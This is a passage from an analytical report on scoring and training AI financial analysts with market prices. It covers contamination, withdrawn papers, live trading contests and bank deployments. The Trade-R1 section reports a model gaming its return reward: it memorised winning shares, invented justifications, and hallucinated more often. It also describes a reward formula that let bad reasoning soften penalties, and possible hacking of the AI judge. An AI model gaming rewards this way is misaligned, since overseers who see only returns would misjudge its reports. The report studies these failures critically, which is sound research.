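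The choice of scoring model can change the conclusion of a market test. When Boustanifar and Mansouri related the scores to share returns around the calls, the result for sentiment had the same sign with every model, but its size varied by up to 60 percent. For some other measures, switching models changed the sign or whether the result was statistically significant. An evaluator who scored AI analysts this way could get a different ranking by switching to another company's model.

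Averaging over several models helps with rankings. If two models have a correlation of 0.52, a standard formula puts the reliability of a seven-model average at

7 × 0.52 / (1 + 6 × 0.52) = 0.88

In the study, the average score met the 0.80 threshold for ranking texts reliably on ten of the thirteen measures, but its level was stable on only five. Claiming that one report is more optimistic than another is therefore safer than claiming that a report scores 0.6. The main tests used inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer frontier models agreed more, but a substantial gap remained.

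### Look-ahead contamination

A model that reads a 2015 filing today may have learned from its training data what happened to the company in 2016. This look-ahead contamination can make a backtest worthless. GPT-4o, for example, can give the exact level of the S&P 500 on certain dates before its knowledge cutoff in October 2023, and past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

The effect doesn't have to be large to mislead. Suppose a model can predict the direction of earnings 55 percent of the time, and also remembers the answer in one case out of ten. Its measured accuracy will be

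0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 55% = 59.5%

An evaluator could check whether a model is relying on memory by comparing its accuracy before and after its training cutoff. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 59.5 to 55 percent requires about 1,900 independent forecasts on each side of the cutoff. A smaller sample can easily fail to distinguish memory from skill.

A quicker check is to ask the model for last year's earnings or the price on a given day without giving it any documents. If it answers correctly, the backtest is suspect. But a model that fails to answer may still have the information, because a different question could bring it out. Telling the model to pretend it is 2015 doesn't remove the information.

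#### Masking names and dates

Another approach is to hide details that could help a model recall the outcome. Wang and colleagues replaced company names, stock symbols, dates and years with placeholders and reran Qwen3-32B. Its RankIC fell from 0.076 to 0.072 for the filing day and from 0.039 to 0.028 for the next day. Both remained clearly above zero, and they conclude that the signal doesn't depend on recalling outcomes from explicit identifiers.

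That conclusion is reasonable, but it covers only explicit identifiers. The text and most of the numbers remained, and a model can often work out the company and period from a few details, such as a description of a new phone and a well-known chief executive's strategy. The fall of nearly 30 percent in the next-day score might reflect lost memory of what happened next, but masking also keeps the model from using legitimate background knowledge, such as what a company sells and how it has handled past recessions. The researchers don't report a test of whether the fall is larger than chance would produce.

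Replacing each company's table of financial ranks with another company's lowered the filing-day RankIC from 0.072 to 0.049, so the model was clearly using the right company's figures. The drop doesn't show whether the model was reasoning from those figures or using them to recognise the company, although ranks reveal much less about a company's identity than the original figures would.

Contamination is a particular problem when it can affect only one of the models being compared. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with ridge regressions trained only on returns from earlier years. Between 2013 and 2024, the language model scored 0.101 and the better regression 0.074. But the language model was released in 2025 and its training was not restricted in this way, so some of its lead may come from hindsight.

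#### Models that stop at a date

A more thorough solution is to train models only on text that existed at the time. Songrun He, Linying Lv and colleagues trained two such model families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, in 2025. When they used the models to trade on financial news, the Sharpe ratios were comparable to those from a much larger Llama model with no such restriction, which suggests that contamination added little in that task. Contamination could matter more for annual earnings, where there are fewer outcomes and people write about each one for years. Time-limited models also can't show how well a current frontier model would have done, since nobody can train a frontier model on only the text available in 2005.

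Testing a finished model on later events avoids these problems, provided that it can't search the web for articles written after the date of its forecast. Lopez-Lira and Tang used this design and found that GPT-4's performance relative to GPT-3.5 improved later in the sample, whereas one would expect it to decline if GPT-4 had some knowledge of the first months from its training. But each new model needs a new test period, and after one quarter even a strategy as good as theirs would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1.5.

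### Two withdrawn papers

There are reasons besides contamination to distrust an impressive backtest. Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev of the University of Chicago have withdrawn two papers that reported some of the more striking early results on AI and financial analysis.

*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and explained the market's reaction better. This finding, if true, would have directly supported using market reactions to judge AI summaries. Nikolaev withdrew the paper on 9 October 2025, after it had been public for more than two years and gone through four versions. According to the withdrawal notice, a co-author independently tried to replicate key results using the approach described in the paper, and the analyses "did not yield results supporting the reported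 findings". The notice doesn't explain what went wrong.

The other paper, *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024), reported that GPT-4 could predict more accurately than human analysts whether a company's earnings would rise or fall. The model's only input was standardised financial statements without company names. *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, gave the accuracy as 60.4 percent for GPT-4 and 52.7 percent for analysts.

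Nikolaev withdrew this paper on 20 February 2025, and the notice on its first version gives no reason. The policy brief's page says that the brief is temporarily withdrawn for revision at the author's request and will probably return. Neither notice mentions a failed replication, so it would be wrong to assume that this paper had the same problem as *Bloated Disclosures*. It would be unwise to rely on its figures until a revised version appears. Wang and colleagues still cite it, as does *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026).

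If GPT-4 had been no more skilled than the analysts, remembering about one outcome in six would have been enough to raise its accuracy from 52.7 to 60.4 percent. The researchers tested for memory and concluded that it didn't explain the result. They may have been right, but someone outside the team would need to confirm this by repeating the tests on the same version of the model, which becomes impossible once the provider retires that version.

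### Do other yardsticks rank the same analysts first?

The JPMorgan study by Haque and colleagues graded the same five sources in several ways, so its price scores can be compared directly with other measures. Experts helped define four aspects of quality (coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth), and GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 to 4.

| Source | Report quality | Average error of financial forecasts | Stock calls right, 3 months | Stock calls right, 6 months |
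|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional firm | 2.84 | 17.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 51.4% | 61.8% |

The rank correlation between report quality and correct stock calls is about 0.67 at three months and −0.56 at six months. Sources with more accurate financial forecasts did worse on stock calls at both horizons. With only five sources, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant by conventional standards, so these results are not enough to establish that the measures conflict.

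Some of the disagreement may come from the study's scoring, which counts a buy rating as correct if the share price rises at all. In a rising market, a source that rates nearly everything a buy will score well even if it can't tell good companies from bad ones.

Haque and colleagues also calculated a loss that depends on how far the share moved relative to a benchmark. By that measure, the professional firm came first at three months, Gemini second and Grok last. This ranking is close to the ranking by report quality, with a correlation of about 0.8, which is the best agreement between prices and rubrics in the study. At six months, the correlation is about −0.1.

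#### Rubrics without outcomes

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics practical for large-scale use. They took 104 real questions from users of a financial research service and collected reports from ten AI products on each. Language models then wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria based on those reports. The researchers kept a criterion only if three AI judges agreed on whether each of the ten reports met it, and if it separated at least one report from the others. That left 2,600 criteria, and the products met between 22 and 59 percent of them.

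On a sample of 4,052 judgments, an AI judge agreed with a human analyst about 85 percent of the time, while two human analysts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. When all three AI judges agreed among themselves and all three humans did too, the two groups gave the same answer in 98.7 percent of cases. Requiring unanimity on both sides inflates that figure because it leaves out the difficult cases.

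Luan and colleagues also report that removing criteria that every product passed or every product failed left the ranking unchanged. This was inevitable, because such criteria add the same number of points to every product.

A larger limitation is that none of the criteria has to predict anything. The researchers say that "gold" here means reproducible and informative, and doesn't prove that every criterion is correct. Judges can agree that a report discusses interest-rate risk even if it gets the effect of interest rates wrong. Requiring the judges to be unanimous could make this worse by favouring points that are easy to check over points that need insight. When one judge was run repeatedly, its answers on criteria about insight were the least stable, and 10 percent of them changed at least once.

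The users asked their questions in February and March 2026, and many of the questions were about stock trends or trading advice. Enough time has passed to compare those reports with later prices. That comparison would show whether products that meet more criteria also give better advice, which the rubric scores alone can't show.

#### Realised earnings

The evidence on earnings is more consistent and mostly favors professional forecasters. In the filing study by Wang and colleagues, the strongest models beat the median analyst on only 40 to 43 percent of next-quarter earnings forecasts. In the JPMorgan study, the professional firm beat every AI agent on revenue, operating income and net income. Its overall lead in the table is small mainly because its free cash flow forecasts were off by an average of 52 percent. GPT-4 was also less accurate than human analysts when it acted as a sell-side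 analyst and forecast earnings from press releases issued around its knowledge cutoff. The main result favoring AI has been withdrawn.

All of these tests used models that are now well behind the best available, so they don't show how current models would perform. They do suggest that realised earnings give a more stable comparison between people and AI systems than share prices do.

Resemblance to human analysts is a poor substitute for testing against past or live prices. When Wang and colleagues asked models to adjust the analysts' average forecast instead of writing their own, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41 to 60 percent. But the average error against reported earnings also rose, and the adjustments seem to have made many forecasts worse. An evaluator who rewarded models for resembling analysts would have preferred the less accurate method.

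Individual models also ranked differently on earnings forecasts than on return predictions. Llama-Fin-8B was the only model to beat the median analyst more than half the time, doing so in 52.5 percent of cases when it adjusted the analysts' average forecast. Given the same information, it had a RankIC of 0.008 for next-day returns, among the lowest of the thirteen models.

### Live trials

A live trial removes contamination completely, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. It also makes it harder to run a test many times and report only the best version. However, researchers have to wait for new prices to gather more evidence.

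In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max finished up about 22 percent and DeepSeek's model up about 5 percent. The other four lost money, from about 31 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 63 percent for GPT-5.

The contest gives almost no evidence about which model trades best, despite these large differences. By the Sharpe-ratio rule, a strategy would need an annual ratio above nine to reach a t-statistic of 2 in 17 days. The winner's result could also be luck. The six accounts lost 28 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six equally skilled traders had results with that average and spread, the best of them would typically finish 1.27 standard deviations above the average, at a gain of about 16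 percent, which is not far from the actual winner's 22 percent.

The contest does show that some models took enormous risks. An account can't lose 63 percent in 17 days without large or highly leveraged bets, and a short trial is enough to conclude that an adviser who does this is unsuitable for most clients. Live trials may be more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for ranking skill.

Haofei Yu, Fenghai Li and Jiaxuan You ran a longer trial in 2025 called LiveTradeBench. For 50 days, 21 models traded at live prices, managing portfolios of American shares and of contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Models with high scores on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, didn't trade better than the others.

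One interpretation is that trading requires abilities that chatbot votes don't measure. That may be true, but the trial was too short to show it. Suppose the models' true annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which would be a large spread in skill. Over 50 trading days, luck alone gives a measured ratio a standard deviation of about 2.2. Even if LMArena scores matched trading skill perfectly, the expected correlation with measured results would be only

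0.5 / √(0.5² + 2.2²) = 0.22

With 21 models, chance often produces a correlation of that size, so the trial would probably have found no clear relationship in either case. This assumes that luck affected each portfolio independently. If the portfolios held similar shares, some of the luck would cancel out when they were compared, making a relationship slightly easier to detect.

Adding models to a contest makes the winner look better without making the result more reliable. The best of 21 equally skilled traders will on average finish about 1.9 standard deviations above the group's mean, which is nearly enough to pass a conventional significance test for a single trader. The organisers would need to test the winner again on new data before anyone could rely on the result.

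Live contests could also collect more evidence per day. A portfolio reduces a model's scores for hundreds of companies to one return, whereas a RankIC uses the score for each company. An organiser could have every model score each quarterly filing when it appears, record the scores with a timestamp, and compare them with later returns. If a model predicted returns as well as Qwen3-32B did in the backtest, a little over a year might be enough to show that it does better than guessing.

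Determining which of two good models is better would still take far longer. When Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with the right and the wrong financial figures, the difference between its two scores had a standard deviation of about 0.28 across filing dates. If the difference between two models' scores varies by a similar amount, detecting a true gap of 0.02 in RankIC would take around 1,500 filing dates, or 27 years at the rate dates occurred in that sample. Including many more companies on each date would shorten this considerably, but probably not to the few months that a model stays current.

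## Training models on market returns

A score too noisy to rank two good models within a year may still be useful for training. A trainer doesn't need to know which of two reports was better, as long as better reports earn higher rewards on average, because small adjustments in the right direction add up over thousands of examples. But training also reinforces anything else that happens to go with high returns, including lucky guesses and bad habits.

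### From a price to a reward

The model reads the news from some past morning, writes an analysis and ends with a decision, such as a list of shares to buy. The training program looks up how those shares did over the following days and turns the result into a reward. Most of the recent projects use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times and each answer gets

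advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers pick shares that return 6, 2, −1 and −3 percent. The average is 1 percent and the standard deviation 3.4 percent, so the advantages are about +1.5, +0.3, −0.6 and −1.2. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The comparison cancels any market movement that affected all four portfolios equally, but not the luck of individual shares.

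Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer that earned 6 percent cited a contract that doesn't exist, and the shares rose for some other reason, the model becomes slightly more likely to invent contracts. But because the prices are historical, the model can't earn reward by moving the market, as a deployed AI analyst might.

### Stock prices in place of human feedback

ChatGPT learned partly from people's ratings of its answers, which are expensive to collect. In *FinGPT* (June 2023), Yang, Liu and Wang proposed replacing those ratings with stock prices. They also labelled news items positive, negative or neutral according to how far the share price moved. A second paper from the project, also titled *FinGPT* (2023), calls this market feedback "free annotations".

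Labels from market returns are free, but while a human rater judges the answer, a price change also reflects what traders already expected and whatever else happened that day. Saqur (2024) accepts this fully in *What Teaches Robots to Walk, Teaches Them to Trade too*, arguing that if new iPhones get terrible reviews and Apple's shares rise, the correct label for the news is positive. This makes sense for a trading signal, but an AI analyst that writes reports would get no reward for describing the reviews correctly unless the description helped predict the price.

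Saqur trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict whether the market would rise, fall or stay about the same, using the next day's movement as feedback. Saqur proposes that the deployed model keep updating as new prices arrive. On three standard sets of rise-or-fall questions, it was right 60 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 49 percent for GPT-4. But the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was only 0.001 to 0.051. A model with no correlation can be right 62 percent of the time only if one of the two outcomes occurs at least that often. The accuracy therefore probably comes from favouring the more common answer, unless there is an error in the figures. The result on Saqur's own three-way questions is more promising, at 72 percent compared with 44 percent for GPT-4.

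Grover (2025) soon applied the same idea in *FinRLlama*, using market feedback to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter model. The model won one of the tasks in a 2024 contest on AI and finance.

### Trading-R1 and its reports

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write whole investment reports. The model first learned to organise a report, then to support its claims with quotations and sources, and finally to choose one of five ratings from strong sell to strong buy. Each stage began with example reports and continued with reinforcement learning.

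To decide which rating was correct on a given day, the researchers calculated the share's returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days from smoothed prices. They divided each return by the share's recent volatility and averaged the results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. They rated the top 15 percent of days strong buys, the next 32 percent buys, the next 38 percent holds, the next 12 percent sells and the bottom 3 percent strong sells. These fixed proportions bias the ratings towards buying, as the researchers acknowledge.

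The recommendations in the example reports came from commercial models that did not reveal their full reasoning, and other models then wrote out steps that could have led to those recommendations. The small model therefore learned from reasoning written after the answer was known, which is an odd way to teach a model to base its rating on its analysis.

In a test on five large technology companies and an S&P 500 fund from June to August 2024, Trading-R1 returned an average of 5.0 percent. GPT-4.1 returned 3.2 percent, and an untrained model of the same size lost 1.1 percent. Three months is too short to show much, since even the best Sharpe ratio, 2.72 for Nvidia, corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.4. The training data ran from January 2024 to May 2025 and excluded the test months, but it included later months, which could have taught the model which of these companies went on to do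 well.

Xiao and colleagues suggest treating the backtest as evidence that the model writes well-grounded reports, not as a promise of trading profits. Anyone using returns for oversight would like to make the same inference, but a later experiment gives a strong reason to doubt it.

### Higher returns with worse reasoning

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to pick Chinese shares. Each prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of news and market data, along with one of fifteen investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days in excess of the Chinese CSI 300 index, minus trading costs:

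r = the sum of wᵢ × (ρᵢ − ρ_index) − 0.30%

Here ρᵢ is the ten-day return of share *i*, ρ_index is the index's ten-day return, and wᵢ is the fraction of the portfolio in share *i*, based on the company's market value. If the portfolio gains 4 percent while the index gains 1 percent, the reward is 2.7 percent.

This measure is cruder than an abnormal return because it ignores how strongly each share follows the market. In a rising market, a model can earn reward just by picking shares that rise and fall more than the index.

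The researchers trained the models on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested them on data from July to October 2025. They also tested the models over the same four months on American shares, which were not in the training data. They trained one version on returns alone and two others on returns combined with a process score for the reasoning. A separate AI judge gave this score, from 0 to 1, based on whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed.

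| Training reward | China: return | China: consistency | China: hallucination | US: return | US: consistency | US: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.60% | 0.897 | 1.9% | 16.90% | 0.774 | 6.9% |
| Return only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 22.5% | 12.63% | 0.659 | 14.1% |
| Return plus fixed bonus | 39.38% | 0.956 | 0.4% | 11.40% | 0.758 | 9.2% |
| Return scaled by reasoning | 37.76% | 0.974 | 0.1% | 15.34% | 0.777 | 8.0% |

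Training on returns alone raised the Chinese return by five percentage points, but the consistency score fell by half and hallucination rose about twelvefold. An overseer who saw only the returns would have concluded that the analyst had improved.

The models in the second and fourth rows earned almost the same return in China, 37.62 and 37.76 percent, but one scored 0.437 for consistency and the other 0.974. The overseer could not have told from returns alone which model wrote reports whose reasons matched its decisions. In the chess experiment described earlier, rewarding only the final move also weakened the link between a model's analysis and its choice, but much less.

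Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. In their account, the model memorised which shares had done well during training, kept picking them and made up reasons afterwards. The lower return in America fits this explanation, because memorising successful Chinese companies wouldn't help there. But the American news was also in a different language and about a different market, so the result doesn't prove memorisation was the cause.

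In one example from the paper, the model's decision was only loosely connected to its reasons. The prompt specified troubled companies with new management, but there were none in that day's news. The model repeatedly noted this but still favoured companies that had beaten earnings forecasts, reasoning that good results might mean a turnaround was under way. If those shares had then risen, a reward based on returns would have reinforced all of this guesswork.

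### Checking the reasoning against the evidence

To calculate the consistency score, a program first finds every passage in the prompt that mentions a chosen share and keeps those most relevant to the model's answer. The AI judge then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- Factuality: does the evidence support the reasoning?
- Deduction: does the decision follow from the reasoning?
- Consistency: does the decision fit the evidence?

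The average of the three is *s*. Selecting passages first cuts the judge's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. When the judge read the whole prompt instead, the trained model returned only 26.45 percent in China, less than the untrained model.

Averaging the three scores is lenient. A report whose reasoning has no factual support can still get 0.67 if its decision follows from that reasoning and happens to fit the evidence. Using the lowest score would be stricter.

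The researchers tried two ways to combine *s* with the return. The first adds a fixed bonus:

reward = r + 2s

Better reasoning earns the same bonus whether the shares go up or down. The second scales the return:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

The second formula is asymmetric because a simpler version, which multiplied the return by *s*, failed. When the reasoning was bad, it reduced the reward for a gain, as intended, but it also reduced the penalty for a loss.

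| Return | Reasoning score | Return × s | Asymmetric formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 1.0 | +5.0% | +7.5% |
| +5% | 0.2 | +1.0% | +3.5% |
| −5% | 1.0 | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| −5% | 0.2 | −1.0% | −9.0% |

Under simple multiplication, a model that predicts a loss can avoid most of the penalty by reasoning badly. The model trained this way averaged a score of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, and its hallucination rate rose from 10.4 to 17.6 percent. With the asymmetric formula, the scores were 0.975 and 0.966.

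The future return isn't available to the model when it writes, so it can exploit this loophole only to the extent that it can predict which trades are likely to lose. Some of the gap may also exist because badly reasoned trades lost money more often. But the formula still creates the incentive, and anyone who multiplies a market score by a quality score should check what happens when the market score is negative.

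The asymmetric formula can still reward luck more than sound analysis. A gain of 10 percent with a reasoning score *s* of 0 gets a reward of 5 percent, while a gain of 3 percent with a score of 1 gets 4.5 percent. The formula also encourages risk when the reasoning is good. With *s* at 1, gains are multiplied by 1.5 and losses are unchanged, so an even bet between gaining and losing 10 percent has an average reward of 2.5 percent. The model trained with this formula had the largest fall from a peak in the Chinese test, at 12.04 percent, but the formula may not be the cause, since the version with the fixed bonus fell by almost as much, at 11.97 percent.

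### How much of the improvement is real

The test covers only about eight separate ten-day holding periods. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times with different random seeds, and the returns were fairly similar across runs. But all five runs were tested on the same four months of prices, so their agreement doesn't show whether the strategy would work in other months. The Sharpe ratio of the model trained on returns alone implies that its four-month return had a standard deviation of about 20 percent. Even if its returns had a correlation of 0.9 with the untrained model's, the two would typically differ by about nine percentage points by chance, which is more than the actual difference of five.

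The end of the training period may also overlap with the test period. Unless the researchers dropped the last ten trading days of June, the rewards for those days depended on prices in July.

The CSI 300 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.31 over the test period, while the models' ratios ranged from 2.58 to 3.07. The trained models earned about twice the index's return with more than twice its volatility, as one would expect if they had partly learned to pick shares that rise fastest in a rising market.

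The improvement in reasoning is hard to interpret because the researchers used the process score both to train the model and to measure its reasoning. A model trained on a particular judge's scores will usually score well with that judge, either because it reasons better or because it has learned what the judge rewards. The researchers stopped training at a fixed point and say that longer training might teach the model to get around the check, which they call "verifier hacking". Scores from human readers, or from a judge not used in training, could help show whether this had already begun.

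The improvement seen in China didn't carry over to the American results, which are a partial test. The model trained with the asymmetric reward scored 0.777 for consistency there, compared with 0.774 for the untrained model, and its hallucination rate was slightly higher. It did avoid the damage seen in the model trained on returns alone.

That model also earned no more in America than the untrained one. It returned 15.34 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.29 points across the five runs, while the untrained model returned 16.90 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.01 points. Noise could easily explain this difference, as well as the trained model's 2.7-point lead over the version trained on returns alone. The researchers base much of their claim that the method generalises better on that lead.

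Sun and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their method. They treat each return as a true signal plus market noise:

r = r* + noise

When the reasoning score is near 0, the formula halves positive returns, which cuts the variance of the noise by 75 percent. It also halves the signal, r*, so the signal-to-noise ratio for that answer does not change, although the paper concludes that the method improves it. When the reasoning is good, the formula multiplies the return by 1.5, which increases the noise too. If all the answers in a group make money with equally bad reasoning, GRPO undoes the halving completely when it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

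The formula can give well-reasoned answers more weight than badly reasoned ones. This helps if the returns for well-reasoned answers contain more signal, which is plausible but assumed rather than demonstrated.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that reasoning deteriorated sharply than that the fix works. The fall from 0.897 to 0.437 came from a judge that was not used to train this version, and consistency also fell in the American data.

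### Rewarding one event at a time

*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the market's response more carefully. Its data contain 62,400 Chinese news articles, which finance professionals sorted into ten types of event. The reward for each article depends on the share's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) around the news, after removing the effects of the market, the industry and other common factors. This makes it harder for a model to earn reward just by picking volatile shares in a rising market.

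A correct prediction of the CAR's direction scores 1, a neutral one scores 0, and a wrong one incurs a penalty greater than 1 and cancels all other parts of the reward. Those other parts are for identifying the type of event, predicting the size of the CAR and the profit on the trade. The profit counts for less if the model misidentified the event, and a cap stops a few extreme returns from dominating.

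The penalty encourages caution. If it were 1.5 and the reward had no other parts, predicting a direction would have a positive expected reward only when the model had more than a 60 percent chance of being right. That threshold is high for ordinary news. If an event truly moves a share by 0.3 percent and the CAR has a standard deviation of 3.5 percent, the CAR will be in the expected direction only about 53 percent of the time. A model that understood the news perfectly and predicted its direction would be penalized the other 47 percent of the time. The penalty is also the same whether the share moved 1 percent or 20 percent, so the reward doesn't teach the model to avoid large losses.

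The trained model predicted the direction correctly 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for the best competing model. Its accuracy was 54.6 percent when it had learned only from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning added about four points. With roughly 6,000 test articles, that gain is probably more than sampling noise. Removing the profit reward lowered accuracy only to 58.0 percent, which suggests that most of the gain came from other parts of the training.

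That accuracy may overstate the model's ability to forecast, because the event window can include days before the news. Lv's study of analyst reports has the same weakness. The trading test avoids this problem by buying at the next day's opening price, but it lasted less than three months, so the model's Sharpe ratio of 1.31 corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues reward the reasoning only for containing the required sections and not running too long. A model could earn that reward with reasons unrelated to its prediction, so the design doesn't solve the problem that Trade-R1 exposed.

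Another precaution is to leave out unhelpful examples. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RETuning*, consider rewards for correctness alone too noisy to teach a model much about share prices, so they also reward a clear format and agreement between the predicted direction and percentage change. Before reinforcement learning, their model makes eight predictions for each example, and they discard the examples it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This filter removes many price moves that nobody could have predicted from the information given. It may also remove the cases where the model has most to learn, because it can't distinguish a consistent misunderstanding from an unpredictable price move.

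### Changing only which evidence the model reads

*Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) uses market feedback only to adjust which passages a language model receives, and doesn't train the model on returns. Given a piece of company news, the system retrieves related articles and company filings, and an unmodified Llama model uses them to predict abnormal returns over one, three and five days.

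The system keeps a running record for each combination of source (news or filings), event type and forecast period, which makes just thirty combinations. When a forecast proves correct, the sources it cited get credit, and when it proves wrong, they get a mark against them. With *a* credits and *b* marks against, the estimated usefulness of a source is

u = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

A source with 60 credits and 40 marks against it has a usefulness of about 0.6, so the system raises its relevance scores slightly. The adjustment is smaller when there is little feedback and never exceeds 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which prevents a source with a run of luck from displacing all the others.

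The test used 112,640 news items from 2021 to 2023. On a measure that averages accuracy over rises, falls and neutral outcomes, the feedback raised the score from 0.438 to 0.471. Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of returns raised it only to 0.452, and doing both gave 0.468. Randomly shuffling the feedback gave 0.441, so the improvement depended on real market outcomes. The Llama model dates from 2024 and may have memorized some events from the test period, but that would affect the versions with and without feedback about equally.

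The improvement is modest, and the portfolio results are weaker evidence for it. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.84, but a difference that large over three years could easily be chance.

The design suits noisy returns because it uses more than 300,000 forecast outcomes to set only thirty numbers, which a person can read and check. Trade-R1, by contrast, used a single year of prices to adjust eight billion parameters. Since the feedback never changes the language model, it can't train the model to invent better-sounding reasons, but it can't correct the model's reasoning either. If the model misreads a filing and the share happens to move as predicted, the filing still gets the credit.

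## AI analysts in use at banks, data vendors and funds

Firms that use AI analysts in daily work usually can't check how prices moved after each answer, because most of the output stays inside the firm, is mixed with human writing or has no definite release time. Researchers who train a model on past prices can look this up. Among the firms that have described their systems publicly, the hedge fund manager Bridgewater is unusual in offering market results as proof of quality. Others cite expert tests, benchmarks and links to sources.

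### Research departments at banks

The Swiss bank UBS publishes more than 60,000 pieces of research a year, and its analysts have twenty AI tools to help produce them. Celent's *AI Powered Analyst* (2026), a summary written for an industry award, lists tools that draft scripts for client calls and videos. Another tool, available since late 2024, generates "first read" notes, the short comments that banks send out soon after a company reports earnings. At the end of 2025, UBS began piloting a chatbot that answers questions about its research.

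For the videos, a language model turns an analyst's report into a script, which an animated copy of the analyst reads to clients. Analysts choose whether to take part, according to Swissinfo, and they approve the script before UBS makes the video, according to Fortune's *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* (2025). Celent credits the tools with better research and fewer errors, but gives no error rates and doesn't mention who checks a first-read note.

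UBS sends clients dated publications, so market reactions could in principle be used to score them. This would work badly for first-read notes, which come out while the share price is still reacting to the earnings. It would also work badly for videos, which repeat reports that clients already have, so the price response should be close to zero however good the video is.

A better test would be to choose at random which half of the reports analysts draft with AI. If all 60,000 publications were independent company reports, a year-long test would probably detect a difference of 0.08 percentage points between the average three-day price responses of the two halves. If they contained only a tenth as much independent information, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.25 points, which is most of the 0.3 percent by which a report might move a price.

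Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT is harder to score from market reactions. Morgan Stanley (2024) describes it as an assistant for its investment bankers, traders, salespeople and researchers. It finds and summarises material from the more than 70,000 reports the bank publishes each year. Its answers apparently go straight to the employee who asked, so a trader who buys after reading one leaves no public record of it. The bank could compare its own logs with later trading profits, but those profits would reflect the trader's skill as well as the quality of the assistant's answers. OpenAI, which supplies the model, says Morgan Stanley uses feedback from its experts to test every AI use before deployment, including how well a model summarises documents.

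JPMorgan's economists use AI to judge whether central bankers' speeches are hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish, according to Markets Media's *AI is 'Game Changer' for JP Morgan Research* (2025). This use suits a market score much better because each speech has an exact time and bond yields respond within minutes, so the bank could check each label against the move in yields. As with GPT-4 and news headlines, this would reward the model for interpreting speeches the way traders do, even when traders are wrong.

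### Bloomberg's assistant

Bloomberg sells prices, news and documents to finance professionals through its terminals. Its first AI tool summarised earnings call transcripts, according to IT Brew (2025). Its newer assistant, ASKB, draws annotated charts, writes code for further analysis and reads documents users supply, according to a feature list in Markets Media. In Technology Magazine (2026), Bloomberg's Amanda Stent prioritises accuracy over speed and says clients want to separate a company's own perspective from those of analysts and journalists.

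Bloomberg publishes a track record for some of the data behind ASKB. According to A-Team Insight, terminal users can see how closely Bloomberg's Second Measure transaction data matched the figures companies later reported. This comparison checks only the data, and an assistant can still draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data.

ASKB's answers have no common release date. Users often ask about a share because its price has just moved, so the timing of their questions would be related to price moves regardless of ASKB's answers. Bloomberg could avoid this problem by having ASKB answer the same questions about every company each quarter, then comparing the dated answers with later earnings.

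### Bridgewater's AI fund

In 2024 Bridgewater launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning to make decisions (Fortune, 2024). Bridgewater says in a risk disclosure that its "artificial investment associate" uses AI tools to generate the investment logic the fund follows. The main product is therefore a portfolio, and there is no research note. People control risk management and have a manual kill switch, according to The Wealth Advisor.

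Bridgewater's AIA Labs calls managing real money in live markets "the ultimate test" and says the firm's AI systems now manage billions of dollars. According to Institutional Investor, the AIA Labs 15 fund gained 11 percent in 2025, while Bridgewater's flagship, Pure Alpha 18 Percent, gained 34 percent.

This comparison is weak evidence against the AI fund. The numbers in the funds' names appear to be their target annual volatilities. If so, and if the funds' returns are independent, the difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, which is the size of the gap in 2025. The AI fund's 11 percent gain is equally weak evidence in its favour. With cash paying about 4 percent, the gain implies a Sharpe ratio of just under 0.5, and the fund would need to sustain that ratio for about 18 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

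A fund's returns depend on its data, its trading costs and the limits people place on risk, as well as on the AI's analysis. Bridgewater says its systems explain their logic in ways that people can question. Those explanations need to be checked separately from returns, because two versions of Trade-R1 earned almost the same return in China even though only one gave reasons that matched its decisions.

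### Products from AI laboratories

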